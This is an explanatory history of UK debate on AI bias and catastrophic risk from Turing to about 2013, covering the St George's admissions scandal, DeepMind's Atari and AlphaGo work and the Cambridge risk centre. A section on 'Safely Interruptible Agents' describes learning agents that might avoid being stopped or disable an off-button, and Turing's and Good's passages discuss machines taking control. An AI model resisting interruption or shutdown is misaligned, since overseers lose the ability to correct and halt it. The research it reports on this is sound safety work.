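# Bias, discrimination and catastrophic risk in UK debate about AI after 2012

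## What worried people in the UK about AI before 2012?

Debate in the United Kingdom about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has centred on two kinds of harm. The first is unfair treatment, because a computer system that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place may treat some groups of people worse than others. The second is catastrophe, because a very capable system may escape its makers' control or help someone kill vast numbers of people. AI began to improve quickly around 2012, and some researchers in the UK, including people at the London company DeepMind, warned that it could end in disaster. Parliament and government focused on bias, transparency, data protection and jobs for most of that decade, and ministers took up catastrophic risk mainly between 2021 and 2023.

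The mathematician Alan Turing talked on the radio about machines taking control in 1951. Thirty-seven years later, in 1988, the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced the law against racial discrimination, reported on a discriminatory computer program. This history fits badly with a familiar account in which British concern started with bias and moved on to catastrophe during the 2010s.

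### The terms of the debate

An algorithm is a set of steps that leads from an input to a result. *Algorithmic bias* occurs when a computer system systematically treats some groups worse than others without good reason. In law, *discrimination* is unfavourable treatment or effect linked to a characteristic that the law protects, such as race or sex. The two usually occur together, but not always. A program that marked down left-handed applicants for no reason would be biased, but British law does not list left-handedness as a protected characteristic.

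*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems. *Existential risk* is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

Programmers traditionally gave computers explicit rules. In *machine learning* they supply examples instead, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit those examples. *Deep learning* is machine learning with large neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit combines the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts these weights. Most advances in AI since 2012 have depended on deep learning. AI systems in 2012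 did narrow jobs, such as naming the objects in a photograph. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI that far surpasses people at those tasks.

### Turing and Good on machines beyond human control

Turing used neither of those last two terms, but he had both ideas. He had helped to break German ciphers during the Second World War, and by 1951 he was working at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first computers. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length from two talks that Turing gave on BBC radio that year. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", first broadcast on 15 May, Turing reasoned that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, the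 species would "feel greatly humbled". He said that pigs or rats might in theory overtake humanity too, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived beside them for so long without the animals growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was nearer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

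His other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), went further. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester. Jack Copeland's introduction to the talk describes the programme's format. Turing asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected intellectuals to resist for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be wrong to, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking started, he argued, it would probably soon outstrip human powers, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

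Turing credited that ending to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, so the fear already existed in Victorian times. Butler had tried out the idea in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. Taylor and Dorin connect the letter with Butler's recent reading of *On the Origin of Species*.

Gonçalves reads Turing's broadcasts as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing did believe that such machines were possible, and he hoped they would help to spread power more widely. He does not fit easily as a forerunner of later warnings, because he predicted a loss of control without treating it as a disaster that somebody ought to prevent, and he did not explain why cleverer machines would want or seek control. Still, he seems not to have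 been only joking when he told his audience that the prospect was "something which can give us anxiety".

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester and Turing's best-known critic there, was alarmed by a theory about people rather than by what a machine might do. In a lecture in June 1949, he complained that the idea that people think like machines suited political dogmas hostile to human happiness and eroded religious beliefs that supported social conduct.

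The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on the wartime ciphers, turned the idea into an argument with stated premises. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
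3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought the fourth step unquestionable, but it does not follow from the first three. They show that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but not how large the later improvements would be or how quickly they would come. If each redesign brought half the gain of the one before, for example, even an endless series would bring only twice the gain of the first. There would be an explosion only if the gains did not shrink so quickly, and Good gave no proof that they would not.

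In his proviso, Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, but people could rely on that explanation only if the machine were already docile.

Good also answered the objection that nobody would bother to build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess about the direction of research. He also wrongly thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century.

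Good nevertheless supported the project, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1959 he had written that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually quote the passage on the intelligence explosion but leave out the opening sentence and the proviso about control.

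Barrat also found that Good changed his mind. In a biographical note written for an award in 1998, Good said he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. But nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Good had by then lived in Virginia for three decades, so his pessimism probably had little effect on opinion in Britain.

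### The admissions program at St George's

The best-documented early British case of algorithmic bias involved a simple program that had already been rejecting people for years, whereas the machines Turing and Good argued about did not exist.

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began to write a program to carry out the first sift of applications. Most unsuccessful candidates were rejected at this stage, without an interview. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reported that about 12 people applied for each of the school's 150 places, that the school interviewed roughly a quarter of applicants, and that about 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer.

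Franglen, an assessor himself, studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote a program to imitate them, and modified it until its results matched theirs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program and the human assessors both graded the 1979 applicants and agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. Franglen wanted to save labour and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors, which is a respectable aim and still a common argument for automating decisions.

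The national application form had no question about race, so the program used each applicant's surname and place of birth to classify them as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission for Racial Equality later found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, saw the effect in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode*, recalls walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. He asked Evans to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same candidate to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Evans explained that the first version of the candidate would get an interview and the second would not. A higher score was therefore worse,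 and the program added penalty points, although IEEE Spectrum says it subtracted them. Collier was writing 34 years later, but his numbers are consistent with the Commission's, because the 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

His improvised experiment was sound. He changed only race and sex on the form, so the candidate's grades could not explain the difference.

Lowry and Macpherson reported that as many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. IEEE Spectrum also gives the figure of 60, but out of 2,500 applicants. Those figures put the share at between two and three per cent at most. Collier says the school used the program for four years, which would bring the number affected to as many as 240. If they had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 170 of them would have received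 offers.

Lowry and Macpherson insisted that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected the bias already in the system. Franglen worked out the program's rules himself, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he judged it as engineers judge many learning systems, by how closely it reproduced past decisions. If the people who made those decisions discriminated, the 95 per cent match also measured how closely the program reproduced their discrimination.

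The computer did make discrimination easier to prove. Prejudice in an assessor's head is hard to demonstrate, but the program's rules were written down, and anyone with access could run it twice and compare the results. IEEE Spectrum suggests that other British universities also discriminated, and that investigators caught St George's only because it had put its prejudices into code. Figures from other medical schools are consistent with this. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, which had no such scandal.

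Written rules did not help while nobody was willing to act on them. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. When Collier confronted Franglen in Evans's office, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse".

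The next day, Collier wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality with his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist with whom he had already published research on discrimination in London medical schools. The Commission investigated, found the school guilty of discrimination, and published its report on 25 February 1988. It chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, although it could have done so under the Race Relations Act 1976. The school tried to trace people it might have wronged, and offered places to three of them. The Commission also made recommendations that would fit in a present-day code on AI. It said that everyone involved in selection should find out what the software contains, and that no one person should be solely responsible for any stage. It also wanted the national application form to include a question about racial origin, because without that information nobody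 could check whether a school was treating applicants fairly.

Ministers at the time treated the affair as a matter of race relations and university admissions, and drew no lesson from it about software in general. Hansard's *St George's Medical School*, part of the official record of Parliament, shows the education minister Robert Jackson answering an MP's question four days after the report came out. Jackson said that the school had accepted the findings and revised its procedures, and that his department would discuss the monitoring of applicants with the national admissions bodies. He did not mention the computer. Writers on technology claimed the case as part of their own history only later, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, now files it under the heading "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem".

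The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces early conceptions of algorithmic bias back to Joseph Weizenbaum, an American computer scientist who had worked on a banking computer in the 1950s and who argued that computerisation let large institutions harden existing hierarchies. But he was criticising institutions in general, and his main book on the subject was published in 1976, a quarter of a century after Turing's broadcasts, so the fear of losing control still came first.

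### Oxford's institute and the principles of robotics

Research on the idea of an intelligence explosion had no institutional base in Britain until 2005, decades after Good's paper, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. James Martin, a technology writer and philanthropist, funded it. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts the founding and repeats a staff legend that Bostrom won Martin's interest after sitting next to him at a dinner for donors. Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the institute. The grant came through what is now the Oxford Martin School. According to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding ended in 2012. Other donors took over.

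AI was one of several subjects studied at the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers used philosophy, mathematics and science to study long-term questions about humanity, including the risks of new technology in general. In a statement on its closure in April 2024, the institute said its topics had once struggled to survive at the edges of a single philosophy department. The institute's existence before 2012, and that of a similar centre at Cambridge from that year, is good evidence that some British academics took catastrophic risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the government did.

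The public bodies that paid for robotics research were thinking along other lines. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which distribute public money for research, brought together a group of roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and other scholars to consider how society should govern robots. The group agreed on five principles:

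- Designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Designers should not use the appearance of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users; it should be plain that a robot is a machine.
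- It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

The group started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics but rejected them because Asimov had addressed them to the robots. It held that real rules had to bind the people who build and use robots. Good's approach was nearly the opposite. He asked what would happen once a machine could out-think its makers, while the group treated the machine as a tool for which some person must always answer. The group also did not list racial or sexual bias as a separate problem, although existing law already covered it, and the Data Protection Act 1998 had added some limits on fully automated decisions.

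The principles were advice and had no legal force. The same is true, in differing degrees, of most of the documents in which British politicians later dealt with AI. A select committee, which is a cross-party group of MPs or peers, chooses a subject, takes written evidence, questions witnesses and publishes a report with recommendations that the government is free to reject. Ministers say which recommendations they accept in a government response, normally due within two months. A promise made there is a political commitment that a later minister can drop. A white paper is a better guide to what will happen, because the government uses it to set out its own policy and often its plans for legislation, but it creates no legal duties. Parliament has to pass an Act to create those, or ministers have to make regulations under an existing Act.

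## What did DeepMind achieve, and how did it affect concern about AI?

The neural networks that Good had put his faith in were out of fashion for much of the half-century after 1965. A contest in labelling photographs did more than anything else to revive interest in them.

### AlexNet

From 2010 the organisers of the annual ImageNet challenge gave research teams about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and tested the teams' programs on new photographs. A program made an error if all five of its guesses about a photograph were wrong. The best entry had an error rate of about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up's rate was 26.2 per cent.

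Most rival teams had worked out by hand which edges, textures and shapes a program should look for. AlexNet learned its own features from the pixels by adjusting about 60 million weights during training, which took less than a week on two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, write that the result alerted researchers around the world to the promise of deep learning.

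The margin of victory was one reason. Another was a remark in the Toronto team's paper that all their experiments suggested the network would improve if they simply waited for faster processors and larger datasets, both of which were on the way. If that was right, progress would no longer depend on new ideas about vision.

AlexNet could only label pictures. It pursued no goal and took no actions, so it gave little direct support to Turing's prediction that machines would take control. It mainly changed people's expectations of what might come next, and how soon.

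### The Atari agent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, two years before AlexNet. Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and had worked on computer games such as *Theme Park* before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. He said his aim for the company was to "solve intelligence", according to The Verge's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. DeepMind began with games because a game has clear rules and a score, and a computer can easily play it thousands of times.

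DeepMind's first well-known result appeared in December 2013, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The paper described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The program received the pixels, the score, the possible joystick actions and a signal when a game ended. Nobody told it the rules or which shapes on the screen were enemies.

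The method combined a deep network with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (usually called an *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Here the reward was any change in the score. For each action open to it, the network predicted the total future reward that would follow, counting distant points for a little less than immediate ones. After every move, the training procedure compared the prediction with a better-informed target:

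target = reward just received + γ × (highest predicted value among the next available actions)

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent moves left and gains 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a predicted value of 10. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network had predicted 8 for moving left, the procedure adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is nearer to 10. This is *Q-learning*, an established technique. Researchers had found that it could become unstable when combined with neural networks, partly because successive frames of a game are so alike. Mnih and colleagues stored the agent's experiences and trained on random samples from the store, which broke up those sequences. The agent moved entirely at random at first, and later a tenth of the time, so that it kept trying moves it did not yet expect to work.

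DeepMind's researchers used the same network design and almost the same settings for all seven games. For Space Invaders, they changed how often the agent received an image of the screen, because the enemy lasers blinked in step with the usual interval and didn't appear in the images. The agent beat every earlier program on six games and a human expert on three. The expert's scores are medians after about two hours' practice at each game.

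| Game | Random play | DeepMind's agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The agent did best in games where quick reactions were enough and worst in games that call for long-term planning, such as Seaquest, where it reached about 6 per cent of the expert's score.

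In February 2015 DeepMind published results in *Nature* for an improved version, tested on 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent learned, though nobody had programmed it to, to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would go through and destroy the wall from behind.

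Accounts differ on how the agent compared with people, because DeepMind counted a game as human-level if the agent reached 75 per cent of a professional tester's score. The agent met that standard on 29 of the 49 games. It beat the tester outright on 47 per cent of them, or 23 games, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers that used the agent as a point of reference.

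The strongest contemporary criticism came from cognitive science. Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, pointed out that the agent had about 924 hours of play at each game, while the human tester had about two. Even so, the agent scored less than 10 per cent of the human level at Frostbite, in which the player crosses moving ice floes to build an igloo and must enter it before time runs out. The same learning method could master dozens of games, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each one, so nothing an agent learned from Pong helped it play Breakout. A child who has played one video game, by contrast, starts the next one already understanding that objects persist, that falling is probably bad and that the game is designed to be winnable.

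So the Atari result showed that the learning procedure was general, though what it produced was hardly general at all. This was still new, and it mattered for the argument about risk because AGI would need a method that worked without a programmer's guidance on each task. The failures didn't last, either. Ordinary agents had been stuck in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and long delays between rewards, until the method described in Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. By 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers had succeeded on a set of 57 Atari games.

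### AlphaGo

Go was a harder test. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Chess programs had beaten the best humans in the 1990s by examining enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves. Go has too many sequences for that, and it is hard to judge who is ahead in the middle of a game. After decades of work, the strongest Go programs still played at amateur level.

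Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described AlphaGo, a program that used two neural networks. A *policy network* proposed a few plausible moves, so that AlphaGo could ignore the rest. A *value network* estimated who would win from a given position, so that AlphaGo did not have to play every line out to the end. A search procedure used both networks to explore the most promising sequences of moves. The policy network learned first from the games of human experts, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Sutskever, one of the three people behind AlexNet, was a co-author.

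AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, a result DeepMind announced the following January. Between 9 and 15 March 2016 it played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee had won 18 world titles, and many people considered him the greatest player of the previous decade. AlphaGo won 4–1, and more than 200 million people watched, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

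The match is best known for the 37th move of the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google DeepMind gives the odds of anyone playing the move as one in 10,000. A program that only imitated experts would have been very unlikely to choose it, but AlphaGo found the move through search and self-play. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities until this move changed his mind. He won the fourth game with an equally improbable move, the 78th.

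Move 37 is relevant to the debate about control because it shows that people supervising a machine better than themselves cannot always tell a brilliant action from a bad one. A panel of professionals with the power to veto AlphaGo's errors might well have vetoed its best move. In Go, they could at least wait a hundred moves to find out whether a move was good. But AlphaGo was designed only to win at Go, and none of its moves could hurt anybody.

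Its success also depended on conditions that are rare outside games like Go. Both players can see everything, the rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a computer can practise over millions of games without consequences. DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without human examples, but all three are two-player games in which nothing is hidden. Hassabis sets a higher standard for general intelligence. He writes that a truly inventive system would have to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than a new strategy for playing it.

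The timing probably unsettled people as much as the play did. Silver and colleagues wrote that victory over a professional had been thought at least a decade away, and Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, recalls learning the same thing after the match. The error weakened the common reassurance that experts would see important advances coming, although one bad forecast about a board game could not show when AGI would arrive.

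### What the founders and investors believed

Ritchie and colleagues write that impressive developments at companies like DeepMind began to spark concern about catastrophic risk in the UK from around 2012. That is a reasonable general date for the start of the wider discussion, but their account of cause and effect needs some adjustment, because DeepMind did not publish the Atari work until the end of 2013, and people close to the company were already worried in 2011.

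Legg was one of them. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity. According to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, an interviewer for the website LessWrong asked him in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg answered that much depended on definitions. He said he did not know the probability of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He also ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

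Legg's range is so wide that it mostly shows how uncertain he was. Still, few people start a company whose goal they think has at least a one in twenty chance of killing everyone. Legg also did not think the goal was remote. On 31 December 2011 he repeated an earlier forecast that human-level AGI would most likely arrive around 2025, with 2028 as the average of his estimates.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet-telephone service Skype, held similar views and invested in DeepMind. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?*, a 2011 post on a physics blog, describes a talk he gave at a conference in Copenhagen that August. He said that people would without doubt create an AI superior to themselves in the near future, and that he feared it would wipe them out. He has said that he invested in AI companies partly so that people inside them would listen to concerns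 about safety. An obvious objection is that his money also helps the companies develop AI faster.

His worries were not typical of DeepMind's investors. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the American investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the company's £2 million in early funding. Thiel had said in 2009 that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the great leap in technology taking too long to come.

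Hassabis has tended to stress the benefits of AI, especially for science, but he has also continued to discuss its dangers. In June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of a possible "race to the bottom" between the leading laboratories and called for regulation nimble enough to keep up with them.

### Google's purchase and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reported prices range from about $500 million to $600 million, and the British press gave the figure as £400 million. Facebook had also wanted to buy the company, and Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. DeepMind later said it sold partly to gain access to computing power.

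Google agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind, which attracted attention at the time. Popular Science reported the agreement in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, but admitted it had no idea what that meant. The Guardian repeatedly asked Google and DeepMind who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, at the press conference about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential.

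The 2019 profile in *1843* also reported that lawyers had drawn up an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. If so, the founders had thought seriously about who should own a superhuman machine and had got Google to agree to an answer. But outsiders cannot check whether the board works as a safeguard when its members, powers and meetings are secret. The founders also wanted a legal structure that would make the whole company more independent of Google, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those negotiations without granting it.

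In October 2017 DeepMind opened a separate research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, with Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among its advisers. The unit worked in public, and its remit covered both the social effects of AI and its long-term dangers. It did not take over the powers that the ethics board supposedly held.

The purchase had a larger effect in California. According to Fortune, it alarmed Elon Musk so much that he decided to start a rival laboratory with Sam Altman. Musk feared what one company might do with AGI. In 2015 he, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit organisation that would build AGI for the benefit of humanity.

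### Work on interrupting AI safely

DeepMind's worries about control also led to mathematical research. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published the paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked what happens if a person sometimes has to press a "big red button" to stop a learning agent from doing something harmful. If the agent loses reward whenever someone presses the button, it may learn to avoid being stopped, for instance by disabling the button.

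Their example was a robot in a warehouse. It can stay indoors and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to interrupt the robot and bring it back indoors. Suppose a box from outside earns 1 point and sorting indoors earns 0.6. With half its trips cut short, the robot averages only 0.5 points for going outside, so it learns to stay in. By trying to protect the robot from the rain, the operator has accidentally taught it to neglect the more important job even on dry days.

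Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. *Sarsa*, a method closely related to Q-learning that the Atari agent had outperformed, values a step by the action that actually came next. Its estimate therefore includes the interruptions and comes to 0.5. Q-learning values a step by the best action available next, as in the formula for the Atari agent. The best action after going outside is to carry in a box, which is worth 1 point whether or not the operator sometimes prevents it, so the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, as long as the agent still gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn from. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they showed that a small change makes it so.

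The result was real but narrow. Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, after which work resumes. Their result does not cover a button that cuts the power for good, since the agent would earn no reward afterwards and even ordinary Q-learning would teach it to avoid being shut off. The proof also assumes that the operator notices the harm in time and that the button works. Sixty-five years after Turing's remark about turning off the power, researchers were only beginning to work out when a learning machine would not resist being stopped.

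### DeepMind in Parliament

British politicians paid almost no attention to any of this at first. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, Matt Davies found one mention of DeepMind in Hansard in 2014, the year Google bought the company. It came on 7 July, several months after the sale, in a general House of Lords debate on investment in research and development. The government made no formal statement about the purchase.

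A search for one company's name is a crude measure, because it would miss speeches about AI that did not mention DeepMind and anything ministers and officials said in private. But the result fits with the rest of Davies's account, in which ministers before 2016 saw AI as one part of the "digital economy" and were more interested in putting public services online and in the commercial potential of "big data". The coalition government was also cutting departmental budgets and was reluctant to intervene in industry. In that setting, a foreign company's purchase of a small London laboratory with no products looked either good for British start-ups or unimportant.

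Later regrets about the sale were mostly economic. In his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", the investor Ian Hogarth treated AI as a strategic national resource and asked whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it could still reverse it. Davies cites a figure that explains the anxiety. The UK's share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it. By then DeepMind came up regularly in political talk about AI, and MPs had visited the company during an inquiry in 2016. Politicians could admire it as a national champion without having a view on its founders' fears of extinction.

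### The Royal Free dispute

DeepMind first got into serious trouble with a British public authority over medical records. In September 2015 it signed an agreement with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals in north London, to develop Streams, an app that would alert doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. This is a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill quickly if nobody notices it.

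New Scientist obtained the agreement and published its terms in April 2016. The trust was giving DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, including five years of past data. The records could reveal HIV infections, overdoses and abortions. Most of the patients had no kidney injury, and the trust had not asked their permission.

The trust and DeepMind argued that they did not need to ask patients for consent. Under NHS rules, staff can assume that patients consent to the sharing of their records for their own *direct care*, as when a hospital doctor writes to a GP. The trust said that Streams was direct care, since any patient might develop a kidney injury. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, disagreed. In February 2017 she wrote to the trust that it had handed over the records to test the app, and that patients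 would not reasonably have expected this when they came for treatment. The trust's argument has some merit, because nobody can know in advance whose kidneys will fail, but it is a weaker justification for using 1.6 million real records before the app was used in anybody's treatment.

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforced data protection law, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It had not told patients enough about what would happen to their records, and she was not persuaded that testing the app required so many of them. She did not fine the trust or order it to stop using Streams. The trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an independent audit. She ruled against the trust and not DeepMind because the trust legally controlled the data and DeepMind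 only processed it on the trust's behalf. DeepMind still accepted some of the blame, saying it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and people's fears about a big technology company working in health.

Streams applied a fixed formula from NHS England to blood-test results, and used neither deep learning nor any other AI that DeepMind was famous for. The public argument was therefore about who held the data, on what authority, and whether a Google subsidiary could be trusted with it. DeepMind had also appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health work, led by the former MP Julian Huppert. The panel published its members' names and its findings, so the company was more open about Streams than about the board that was supposed to oversee AGI.

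The law explains much of this contrast. Denham had a statute to apply, the power to demand documents, and an identifiable group of people whose rights were at stake. No British regulator had comparable duties or powers over research towards AGI, and no one could yet identify a person harmed by it. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, but the High Court threw out his claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024.

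## Who warned of catastrophe, and on what grounds?

People who feared a catastrophe from AI had to rely on argument, because they could not point to a broken law or an injured patient. In Britain, these arguments came mostly from Cambridge and Oxford.

### A research centre at Cambridge

The Cambridge centre grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in summer 2011. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who had invested in DeepMind, told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls being impressed that someone who had spent his career with computers took the danger so seriously, though Price had not yet seen a strong case for being quite so pessimistic.

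Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, introduced Tallinn there to Martin Rees. Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, had written about catastrophic risk, mainly from biotechnology. The three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which was still a proposal in 2012, the year usually given for its founding. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge* (2012), a post on a discussion website, dates the first announcement to April. The university publicised the plan in November, and the Associated Press reported in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) that the launch would follow in 2013.

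Price argued that human intelligence is an accident of biology, since the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 1,000 calories a day. He attributed people's dominance over other species to that intelligence, and thought technology would probably produce intelligence free of those limits. People would then lose the advantage that has kept them in charge. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he compared the danger to that facing gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people hate them.

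Price asked those who thought machines could never get that far whether a machine could do what a fish does, or an early mammal. Wherever sceptics drew the line, they would have to say what biology did next that no machine could copy. This is a good argument that superhuman machines are possible, but it doesn't show that they are near. Price said only that they might arrive in this century or the next.

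Newspapers and broadcasters focused on robots. The BBC headlined its report *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* and illustrated it with a picture from *The Terminator*, although the text said the centre would also study biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change. In *Robogeddon*, HuffPost UK described an inquiry into killer robots overthrowing civilisation.

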